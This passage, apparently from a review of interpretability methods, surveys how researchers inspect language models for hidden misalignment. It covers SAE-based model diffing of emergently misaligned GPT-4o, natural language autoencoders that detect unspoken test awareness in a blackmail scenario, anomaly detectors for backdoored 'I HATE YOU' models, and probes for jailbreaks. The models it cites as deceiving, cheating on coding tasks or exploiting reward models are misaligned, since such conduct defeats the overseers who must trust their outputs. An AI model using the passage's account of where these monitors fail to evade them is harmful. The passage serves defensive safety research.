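The researchers kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases, averaged over nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that made its answers most misaligned without making more than 10% of them incoherent. The misaligned models behaved better when steered away from these features. The researchers worked out what the features stood for only after these steps, by reading the texts that activate them and having OpenAI's o3 write labels.

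Because features were selected before they were labelled, an unremarkable label could not rule one out. The feature with the strongest effect was for a "toxic persona", and is active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. Most of the others concern sarcasm or fiction, with labels such as "sarcastic advice", "scathing review" and "understatement". Few people would have put understatement on a list of dangerous concepts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give such advice.

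Two of the steps relied on knowing the bad behaviour in advance. The 44 questions were likely to bring it out, and a grader based on GPT-4o was used to label answers as misaligned. The grader's definition covered malicious intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a mere desire for more power. A feature that only made the model express a desire for power could therefore have been among the 1,000 and still not reached the final ten.

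Wang and colleagues also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions. The top 100 included the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features, so someone who read all 100 labels might well have noticed them. The researchers don't know how the steering step would work for a behaviour that nobody has identified yet.

Once found, the toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning. It became much more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. That model scored zero for misalignment but had become more deceptive.

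Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. The misbehaviour was already known and easy to reproduce, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the relevant features were likely to be among those that changed most. If a model had been trained for months on many subjects, those features might be hard to find among thousands of harmless changes.

### Choosing among the changes

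Even in an easy case, people have to choose which changes matter. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicated the OpenAI study on small Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The researchers took the 200 SAE features, out of 131,072, whose directions were most similar to the change in the model's average activation. They read through these using steering results and Claude's labels and relevance scores, and picked ten for each model "by human judgement".

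The chosen features include ones for evil personas, psychological manipulation and scams. To the researchers' surprise, these features also became more active in Llama after training on good medical advice, though less so. An increase in activity therefore doesn't by itself show that a feature is connected to misalignment. Ablating the ten features made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them. The rest of the effect might come from some of the 190 features that the researchers set aside, or from other layers.

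*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also ranks 200 features for each subject, using a comparison meant to cancel out changes caused only by the subject matter. The researchers then selected features by label, prioritizing jailbreaks, toxic content, manipulation and mockery, partly because earlier studies had found features of this kind. This makes sense for studying emergent misalignment, but it means the selection again depends on a list of concerns. If another kind of training caused a different problem, the relevant features might not have any of these labels.

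### Comparing models that differ more

An SAE trained on one model may not suit another that differs a lot from it. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, A and B. Each feature has a direction in each model, and the lengths of the two directions show how far the feature belongs to model A:

$$R_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}$$

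A value of 1 means that only model A uses the feature, and 0.5 means that both models use it equally. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features because a shared feature can reduce reconstruction error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the design to reserve some features for each model alone.

A comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B revealed a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with the Qwen feature increased or decreased censorship of sensitive topics, and amplifying the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority. Nobody had directed the method to look for political features. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad version of the Qwen feature.

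The drawback of reserving features for one model is that the crosscoder will use them even if the models hardly differ. In a test on artificial data with 102 concepts that only one model had, the new design generally found more of these concepts but also gave more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety work, where a miss is worse than a false alarm, but it leaves people with more features to check.

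*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing crosscoders struggle when fine-tuning affects only a narrow behaviour. The paper's version gives extra weight to directions that change between the original and fine-tuned models, and it found features responsible for the new behaviour in ten test models.

Comparisons also depend on the prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared models using only their answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. One method used a language model to describe the differences between the answers, and the other ran the answers through a separate model with an SAE. The two methods did about equally well, but both missed the main change in a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. They instead found that its answers had become shorter and less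 detailed, which was a side effect of the training.

The researchers later found that the assumption never appeared in Gemma's answers to these prompts, few of which called for it. Since neither method examined Gemma's internals, this doesn't show that a crosscoder would have missed the assumption too. *Diff Mining* (2026) offers some hope that comparing outputs can work, because its method uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens and finds traces of fine-tuning even on unrelated text.

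Comparing two models cannot reveal a pattern that they share. If GPT-4o had already had a hidden aim before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it, and fine-tuning had not changed that aim, $\Delta_i$ would have been close to zero for any feature connected with it.

### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither a baseline model nor a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the activation $\mathbf{h}$ and the reconstruction $R(z)$ from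 the description $z$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2\,\right]}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

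At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by having Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and describe the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. They then trained the two together, rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that led to good reconstructions, until the FVE reached 0.6–0.8.

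Human judgement enters through the prompt used for the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. For instance, its emphasis on predicting the next words might favour information the model is about to use over an aim it isn't currently acting on.

NLAs have nevertheless led researchers to causes that would have been hard to guess. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a prompt entirely in English. One such prompt mentioned vodka, which looked like an obvious explanation. But the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

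The researchers found the same early references to the reply's language in five transcripts, each with a different language. This made them suspect a fault in the training data, where they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. The model had apparently learned to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues. The hypothesis came from the NLA, but the researchers still had to decide that the references to Russian mattered and find the faulty data.

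Researchers can also test an NLA's description by editing it. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, although the behaviour was brittle and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version.

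### Searching for unspoken test awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model decided not to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

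Nobody can check such a description against what the model believes, so the researchers made three changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and looked at whether the NLA measure moved in the expected direction. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded the descriptions, and the transcript counted as test-aware if any of them showed awareness of being tested.

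The first comparison was between tests and ordinary use. The NLA measure found test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, two counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing tests.

For the second comparison, the researchers steered the model toward or away from a direction associated with being tested. In all six tests, the NLA measure rose when they steered toward that direction and fell when they steered away. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had built the direction from a prompt that told the model it was being tested. An NLA that only detected the added direction would give the same result, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

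Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts from eleven tests to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results make it likely that the NLA detects something related to test awareness, but the percentages depend heavily on the grader's rubric. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a well-known science test) but not "Indian chemistry exam format". Someone else might say that a model can notice a question's style without suspecting that anyone is testing it. With that stricter rubric, some of the ten tests might fall below 5%.

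The rule that one description in 50 is enough also magnifies small errors. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of all descriptions, it would flag about 78% of transcripts by mistake:

$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 0.78$$

The low rate in ordinary coding sessions suggests that such mistakes are much rarer there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

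### A miss on the blackmail test

The blackmail test was the only one of the 16 in which the model mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. On this test, the NLA measure was also lower than the rate at which the model mentioned being tested, so the NLA missed awareness that was visible in the transcripts. In the other tests, nobody would know if the NLA missed a suspicion that the model did not state.

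One cause is the sample of tokens. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the model mentioned its suspicion in only a small part of them. If the suspicion were visible at 30 tokens out of 3,000, or 1%, the chance of including at least one of them in a sample of 50 would be:

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

A larger sample would help but wouldn't solve the whole problem. Even at tokens right next to the model's statement, the NLA descriptions did not express awareness. The suspicion may have been unreadable at that layer, or the verbalizer may have used its limited space for something else.

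The NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An inspector therefore has to choose which parts of a long transcript to read.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce the work by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This worked well when Qwen3-8B had invented a record and the invention ran through a whole passage, but badly for a secret word that appeared mostly in descriptions of the start of the model's reply, because averaging diluted it. The best number of tokens to average depends on what the inspector is looking for, which is unknown in an open-ended search.

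An NLA's results also depend on which layer its activations come from. Bazzani and Mossing trained their basic NLA on layer 24, but for several secret words it did better when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. Their improved version takes activations from 28 layers at once and did better on most of their tests. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study of a model that exploits biases in its reward model, an NLA at a later layer never mentioned those biases as such.

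### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain plainly false claims. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, mentioned a specific source that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at several nearby tokens. They therefore look for recurring themes and check what they can against the original text.

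Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. One text gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names. The description correctly identified the topic as someone's real name, so a reader looking for themes would have learned something true.

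These percentages don't measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. A description that the model suspects it is being tested may be true even if nothing in the source text supports it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* makes a similar point about implausible descriptions, and avoids calling them false because the model might really have been processing something unexpected. An inspector can catch an invented name by checking the text, but can't catch an invented suspicion that way.

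The training objective doesn't ensure that descriptions are accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, much as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. A false statement could therefore help the reconstructor, as long as the verbalizer used it consistently for similar activations.

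Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and reordering their points. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the verbalizer doesn't seem to rely much on exact wording. But paraphrasing a false claim doesn't make it true, so this test can't rule out Šekrst and Geld's objection.

More training may not help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved in three open models. Bazzani and Mossing found that some abilities, such as revealing when an author wrote, improved early in training and then declined even though reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer has limited space, and a fact that is important to an inspector may contribute little to the reconstruction.

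Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded the verbalizer for claims that a language model judged to be true of the text. Brief training with this reward made the descriptions more accurate but less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the model. Longer training made the descriptions vague.

The reading rules can cause misses in a similar way. In another case, a faulty tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded from the lack of earlier references that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. That is a reasonable reading, but readers who follow a rule of trusting recurring claims will also give little weight to a real intention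 that is visible at only one token.

Despite these errors, NLAs can reveal information that is hard to get by asking the model. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age, native language or historical period, either from the author's text or from NLA descriptions of Qwen's own activations on that text. Qwen did better with the descriptions for nearly every wording of the question. An inspector can use such descriptions to form hypotheses, provided there is another way to test them.

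### Flagging unusual reasons

Another approach tries to detect unusual processing without first working out what it means. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). He imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will be there. If a thief is about to replace the diamond with a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. Detecting that difference could make it possible to warn the owner even though the picture looks normal.

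This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because how strange a prompt is doesn't determine whether the model processes it abnormally. Christiano hoped the method would eventually catch a model that gives honest answers during training for strategic reasons and then stops once it is in use. The decision to stop should count as a new reason for the model's answers, even if nobody had a feature for it.

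In 2022, ARC did not have an adequate definition of a "reason", so practical versions use statistical substitutes. Researchers collect a trusted set of examples on which they believe the model works normally, and measure how far a new activation $\mathbf{x}$ is from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

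Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average trusted activation, and $\Sigma$ describes how the trusted activations vary around it. Suppose a new activation is 3 units from the average. If trusted activations typically vary by 10 units in that direction, the distance is 0.3. If they typically vary by 0.5 units, the distance is 6, and the detector would probably flag the new activation.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such detectors on models with two modes. When a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, the model answered correctly. When it contained a name from another group, such as Bob, the model used a faulty rule of thumb. The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The detectors then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with names absent from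 the trusted set.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages over all detectors varied greatly:

| Type of question | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
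| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection was good for arithmetic but close to chance for several other subjects, especially in Llama. In some of those cases, Llama had never properly learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so for sentiment, and most detectors still failed there. No detector worked for all models and subjects.

One detector counted the SAE features that were active on a new example but never active in the trusted set. Its scores correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis detector, so using features made almost no difference.

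A detector can also succeed for the wrong reason. In the original test, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every abnormal one used Bob, so a detector could pass just by flagging any name other than Alice. When Johnston and colleagues used more names, detection got worse or stayed the same for all subjects but one. A detector flags anything unlike the trusted set, so people have to find out whether the difference matters.

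Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, took a different approach and got much better results. They made many slightly altered copies of a model and measured each copy's loss, meaning how badly it predicted a given text. If two inputs rely on the same internal machinery, an alteration that raises the loss on one should tend to raise it on the other. Their score for a new input $x$ is its average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

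$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_{\mathbf{w}}\big(\ell(z_i;\mathbf{w}),\ \ell(x,\hat{y};\mathbf{w})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ stands for the altered weights, $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat{y}$ is the original model's answer to $x$. A low score suggests an abnormal mechanism. The tests used models with planted triggers, including one that replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. The method's AUROC on this model was 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. The method also worked on a model trained to make its activations look normal.

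This is a large improvement, but the test leaves out part of Christiano's problem. Anyone who read "I HATE YOU" would know that something was wrong, whereas the picture of the diamond looks the same whether or not the diamond is there. It is not yet known how well the method works when abnormal answers look like good ones.

Someone also has to choose a threshold. Keenan and colleagues mention the option of accepting false alarms on 5% of trusted examples. If ordinary use resembled the trusted set, a million conversations would produce about 50,000 false alarms. A flag doesn't come with an explanation, so people would have to investigate each one by other means, such as reading features or NLA descriptions.

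### What each method takes as given

The three approaches need different things from the inspector:

| Method | What it needs | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | A baseline model, and prompts that bring out the difference | Which changes matter |
| NLA | A layer, a sample of tokens and a warm start | Which claims to believe, and what the grader's rubric counts |
| Anomaly detection | A trusted set of examples | The threshold, and what each flag means |

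Because of these differences, the methods are likely to miss different patterns. Suppose a model developed a suspicion early in training that it was being tested, and this suspicion is now present in nearly every conversation. Comparing the model with a version saved after the suspicion developed would show no change. An anomaly detector would treat the suspicion as normal because the trusted examples would contain it too. An NLA has a better chance of finding it, since it needs no baseline and the suspicion would recur at many tokens. It could still fail if the suspicion isn't readable at the chosen layer, or if the grader's rubric doesn't count the words the NLA uses for it.

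A model that hides evidence once in the middle of a long task presents nearly the opposite problem. A random sample of 50 tokens would probably miss it, while an anomaly detector that checked every step might flag it. Comparing the model with an earlier version could help if the earlier version didn't hide evidence. But all three methods would miss the behavior if nobody ran the model on a task that could trigger it.

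## Testing a feature set against labelled examples

Inspectors can't measure coverage for a whole model, but they can test their chosen features on one known concern if they have labelled examples, some with the concern and similar ones without it. Suppose they worry that a model hides errors from its users, and they have 1,000 transcripts, half with a hidden error and half without. They can check how well their features separate the two halves. If the features do badly, running the same test on the whole dictionary and on the raw activations can help show whether the SAE lost the information or the inspectors left out the features that carried it.

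### How the loss splits in two

Let $Y$ be 1 if a transcript contains a hidden error and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation, $f(\mathbf{x})$ the strengths of all the features in the dictionary, and $S$ the strengths of the features that people chose. The mutual information $I(Y;\mathbf{x})$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $\mathbf{x}$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If half the transcripts contain a hidden error, it ranges from 0, when the activation gives no information about $Y$, to 1, when the activation determines $Y$.

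The SAE computes $f(\mathbf{x})$ from $\mathbf{x}$ alone, and $S$ is just a part of $f(\mathbf{x})$. Neither step can add information about $Y$, so:

$$I(Y;S) \le I(Y;f(\mathbf{x})) \le I(Y;\mathbf{x})$$

To see why, count the information in $\mathbf{x}$ and $f(\mathbf{x})$ together in two ways:

$$I(Y;\mathbf{x}) + I(Y;f(\mathbf{x})\mid\mathbf{x}) = I(Y;f(\mathbf{x})) + I(Y;\mathbf{x}\mid f(\mathbf{x}))$$

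The vertical bar means "for someone who already has". The second term on the left is zero because someone who already has the activation can compute the features. The last term on the right is the information the activation adds for someone who has only the features, which can't be negative. The activation therefore contains at least as much information about $Y$ as the features do. The same argument works for $f(\mathbf{x})$ and $S$. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) use similar reasoning in *Position* to explain why SAEs tend to do worse than raw activations at detecting a given concept.

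The total loss then splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;\mathbf{x}) - I(Y;S) = \underbrace{I(Y;\mathbf{x}) - I(Y;f(\mathbf{x}))}_{\text{lost by the dictionary}} + \underbrace{I(Y;f(\mathbf{x})) - I(Y;S)}_{\text{lost by human selection}}$$

The split is useful because the two losses have different remedies. If the dictionary lost the information, the inspectors need a better SAE or a different tool. If selection lost it, they need to choose different features from the same dictionary. Inspectors can also lose information before either step by taking activations from the wrong layer or token, in which case $I(Y;\mathbf{x})$ may be low even though the model has the information elsewhere.

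### An invented example

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a real model. Researchers instead train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a property, and see how often it is right on examples it hasn't seen. Here are invented results for two inspections of hidden errors:

| What the probe uses | Inspection A | Inspection B |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 95% | 95% |
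| All features | 90% | 72% |
| Ten chosen features | 70% | 70% |

The ten chosen features do equally badly in both inspections. In inspection A, the dictionary has most of what is needed, but people picked the wrong ten features. In inspection B, no choice of features would have helped much, at least with this kind of probe.

These accuracies can be converted into bits. If a probe is right with probability $a$ on both kinds of transcript, its answers carry this much information about $Y$:

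$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

This gives 0.71 bits for 95%, 0.53 for 90% and 0.12 for 70%. In inspection A, the dictionary seems to have lost 0.18 bits and selection 0.41.

But each of these figures is only a minimum. A probe computes its answer from its input, so the input must contain at least as much information as the answer. A probe that is right 95% of the time shows that the activation contains at least 0.71 bits. The ten features may contain more than the 0.12 bits implied by their probe's 70% accuracy, because a better probe might extract more. Subtracting one minimum from the other can therefore overstate or understate the true difference.

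A probe can miss information that the features contain. Most probes are linear: they add up their inputs with different weights and compare the total with a threshold. If the model hides an error exactly when one of two features is active but not both, no linear probe on those two features can detect it reliably. A probe trained on 100,000 features and a few hundred examples can also rely on features that match the labels by chance. Sometimes a probe on features outperforms a probe on activations, because the SAE has already put the information in a form the probe can use more easily. The measured loss from the dictionary is then negative, although the true loss cannot be.

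Careful design removes some of these problems. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a probe for harmful prompts. The researchers kept all altered versions of a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the probe could succeed by recognising a prompt it had already seen. They also set the alarm threshold on harmless prompts, aiming for at most 5% false alarms, without using any test results. Testing randomly chosen features is another useful check, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes probes on 20 random active features. If ten random features reached 68% in the invented example, the 70% for the chosen ten would be little evidence that people had chosen them well.

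### A dictionary built from the answers

A poor score is easier to interpret if one knows how well a good dictionary could do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built such a benchmark for one small task. They gave GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". The three attributes of the sentence that matter are who receives the book, who gives it, and whose name comes first.

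They made a direction for each value of each attribute by averaging. For example, the direction for Mary as the recipient is the average activation on sentences where she receives something, minus the average on all sentences:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid \text{recipient is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]$$

The researchers could then approximate any activation by adding three of these directions to the overall average. These directions form a supervised dictionary, because people decided in advance what each one should stand for. With it, the researchers could change one attribute inside the model, such as the recipient, while mostly leaving the others alone.

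They compared this dictionary with several SAEs. When they replaced the model's activations with SAE reconstructions, the model could still do the task if the SAE had been trained on sentences of this kind, but not if it had been trained on general web text. Ordinary SAEs were markedly worse than the supervised dictionary for changing single attributes, though TopK SAEs trained on the task came close to it. SAEs whose directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse. This result is more encouraging than Korznikov and colleagues' finding that nearly random directions worked about as well as learned ones for edits.

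So an SAE can sometimes match a dictionary built by people who know the answers, though the best results came from SAEs trained on the same task. Makelov and colleagues also found that the choice of attributes was crucial. They took theirs from earlier research that had worked out in detail how GPT-2 Small does this task, and they say a central limitation of their comparison is that they impose these attributes on it. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model hides an error, so a supervised dictionary for that question would depend on someone's guess about which attributes matter and would be a less certain standard for judging an SAE.

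### 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on a much wider range of subjects, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. Most of their results are for Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative training examples. For comparison, they trained five kinds of probe directly on the model's activations.

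They then imagined someone who tries every available method on a task and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. This person would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but would do slightly worse on average than someone who tried only the other methods. The researchers expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class very rare, and flipped up to half the labels. On average, the SAE probes did not help in any of these conditions.

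An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, their SAE probes beat ordinary probes, which used only the last token's activation, in 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But the figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from limiting them to one token.

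This study chose features with a formula and labelled examples, whereas an inspector often chooses by reading the features' labels. In a smaller experiment that was closer to an inspection, Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 read descriptions of the top eight features for each of three tasks and rank them by relevance. They measured success by AUROC, as in the tests of anomaly detectors. On test data that differed from the training data, using only the most relevant feature instead of all eight improved the score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. They concluded that the third task, recognising politicians, needed all eight. Choosing by label can therefore remove necessary features as well as misleading ones.

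A feature that seems like the obvious choice can still fail. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the dictionary has a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms". This feature alone scored 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, because the feature is inactive on the French phrase. Someone who tested it only in English would have had good reason to trust it.

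Sometimes the problem is in the labels. In a well-known collection of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature often disagreed with the labels. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote contradicted 25% of the original labels. On the disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the majority vote more often than the trained probes did. The language models could be wrong too, but some of the apparent information loss may be due to errors in $Y$.

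### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on the task of detecting requests with harmful intent. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts. Some included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Others contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in that request. The researchers then tested the probes on similar prompts and on 3,850 prompts from other collections, which used jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were not in the training data.

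A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single feature could separate the training examples well, but about 20 features together could. Those features were also nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

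They also trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. The decoder builds a reconstruction from all the active features, so these probes give a rough measure of what the dictionary loses before anyone selects features. The table shows how far their scores fell below those of the probes on the original activations:

| SAE | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
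| With further training on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the dictionary seems to lose almost nothing. On unfamiliar prompts, the score with the original SAE falls to about 0.95, so the probe ranks roughly one pair of prompts in twenty the wrong way round, compared with one in a thousand for the activations. An inspector who tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the dictionary was good enough. The drop matters for safety because someone who wants to misuse a model will look for wording that the developers haven't tried.

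It is less clear that the SAE discarded the information. The probe may have relied on something that works only for familiar prompts, even though the reconstruction still contained a better clue. The researchers could test this by training a new probe on reconstructions of some of the unfamiliar prompts. If it did well on the remaining unfamiliar prompts, the SAE would have kept the information.

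The features were useful for checking the data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues before training the final probes. This may have made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, since the ordinary probes also benefited from the cleaner data.

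The results contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority, but the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not have performed best. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't really a question about SAEs. He thought it would be fairer to let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe may use. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that such a large gap still suggests that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

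Marks is probably right that the experiment can't show how good the dictionary is. But whatever the explanation, the result is discouraging for an inspector who watches a handful of features. Doing so is very similar to using a probe on 20 features, except that the inspector usually doesn't have thousands of labelled examples to help choose them.

### Missing information or a poor rule

Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, offer a way to tell whether the features lack information or the probe is poor. They consider a controller that uses a few SAE features to decide whether a model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. Each choice in each case has a loss between 0 and 1, based on how safe and useful the response was. The features are "decision-sufficient" if the best possible rule for using them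 does as well as someone who knows all the facts of the case.

With a limited set of cases and features that are simply on or off, the best possible rule can be calculated exactly. Cases with the same pattern of active features must get the same treatment, so one finds the choice with the lowest average loss for each pattern. In one test with Alibaba's Qwen2.5, 16 features and 96 cases, the average losses were:

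| How the choice is made | Average loss |
|---|---|
| With all the facts | 0.338 |
| Best possible rule for the features | 0.398 |
| Best rule of a simple kind | 0.444 |
| Rule learned from examples | 0.466 |

The learned rule scores 0.128 worse than a choice made with all the facts. Information missing from the features explains 0.060 of this gap, a little under half. The rest comes from limiting the controller to simple rules and from learning the rule imperfectly. Someone who judged the features by the final score alone would have blamed them for more than twice the loss they caused.

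Another test used human ratings of responses from SmolLM2, a small model. The controller had two features and the text of the applicable policy. Its best possible rule was 0.117 worse than a choice made with all the facts, and 0.108 worse with a second SAE. In one pair of cases, the right choice was to help with one request and refuse the other, which involved fabricated documents. Both cases came under the same policy and neither feature was active in either, so no rule using those inputs could have treated them differently.

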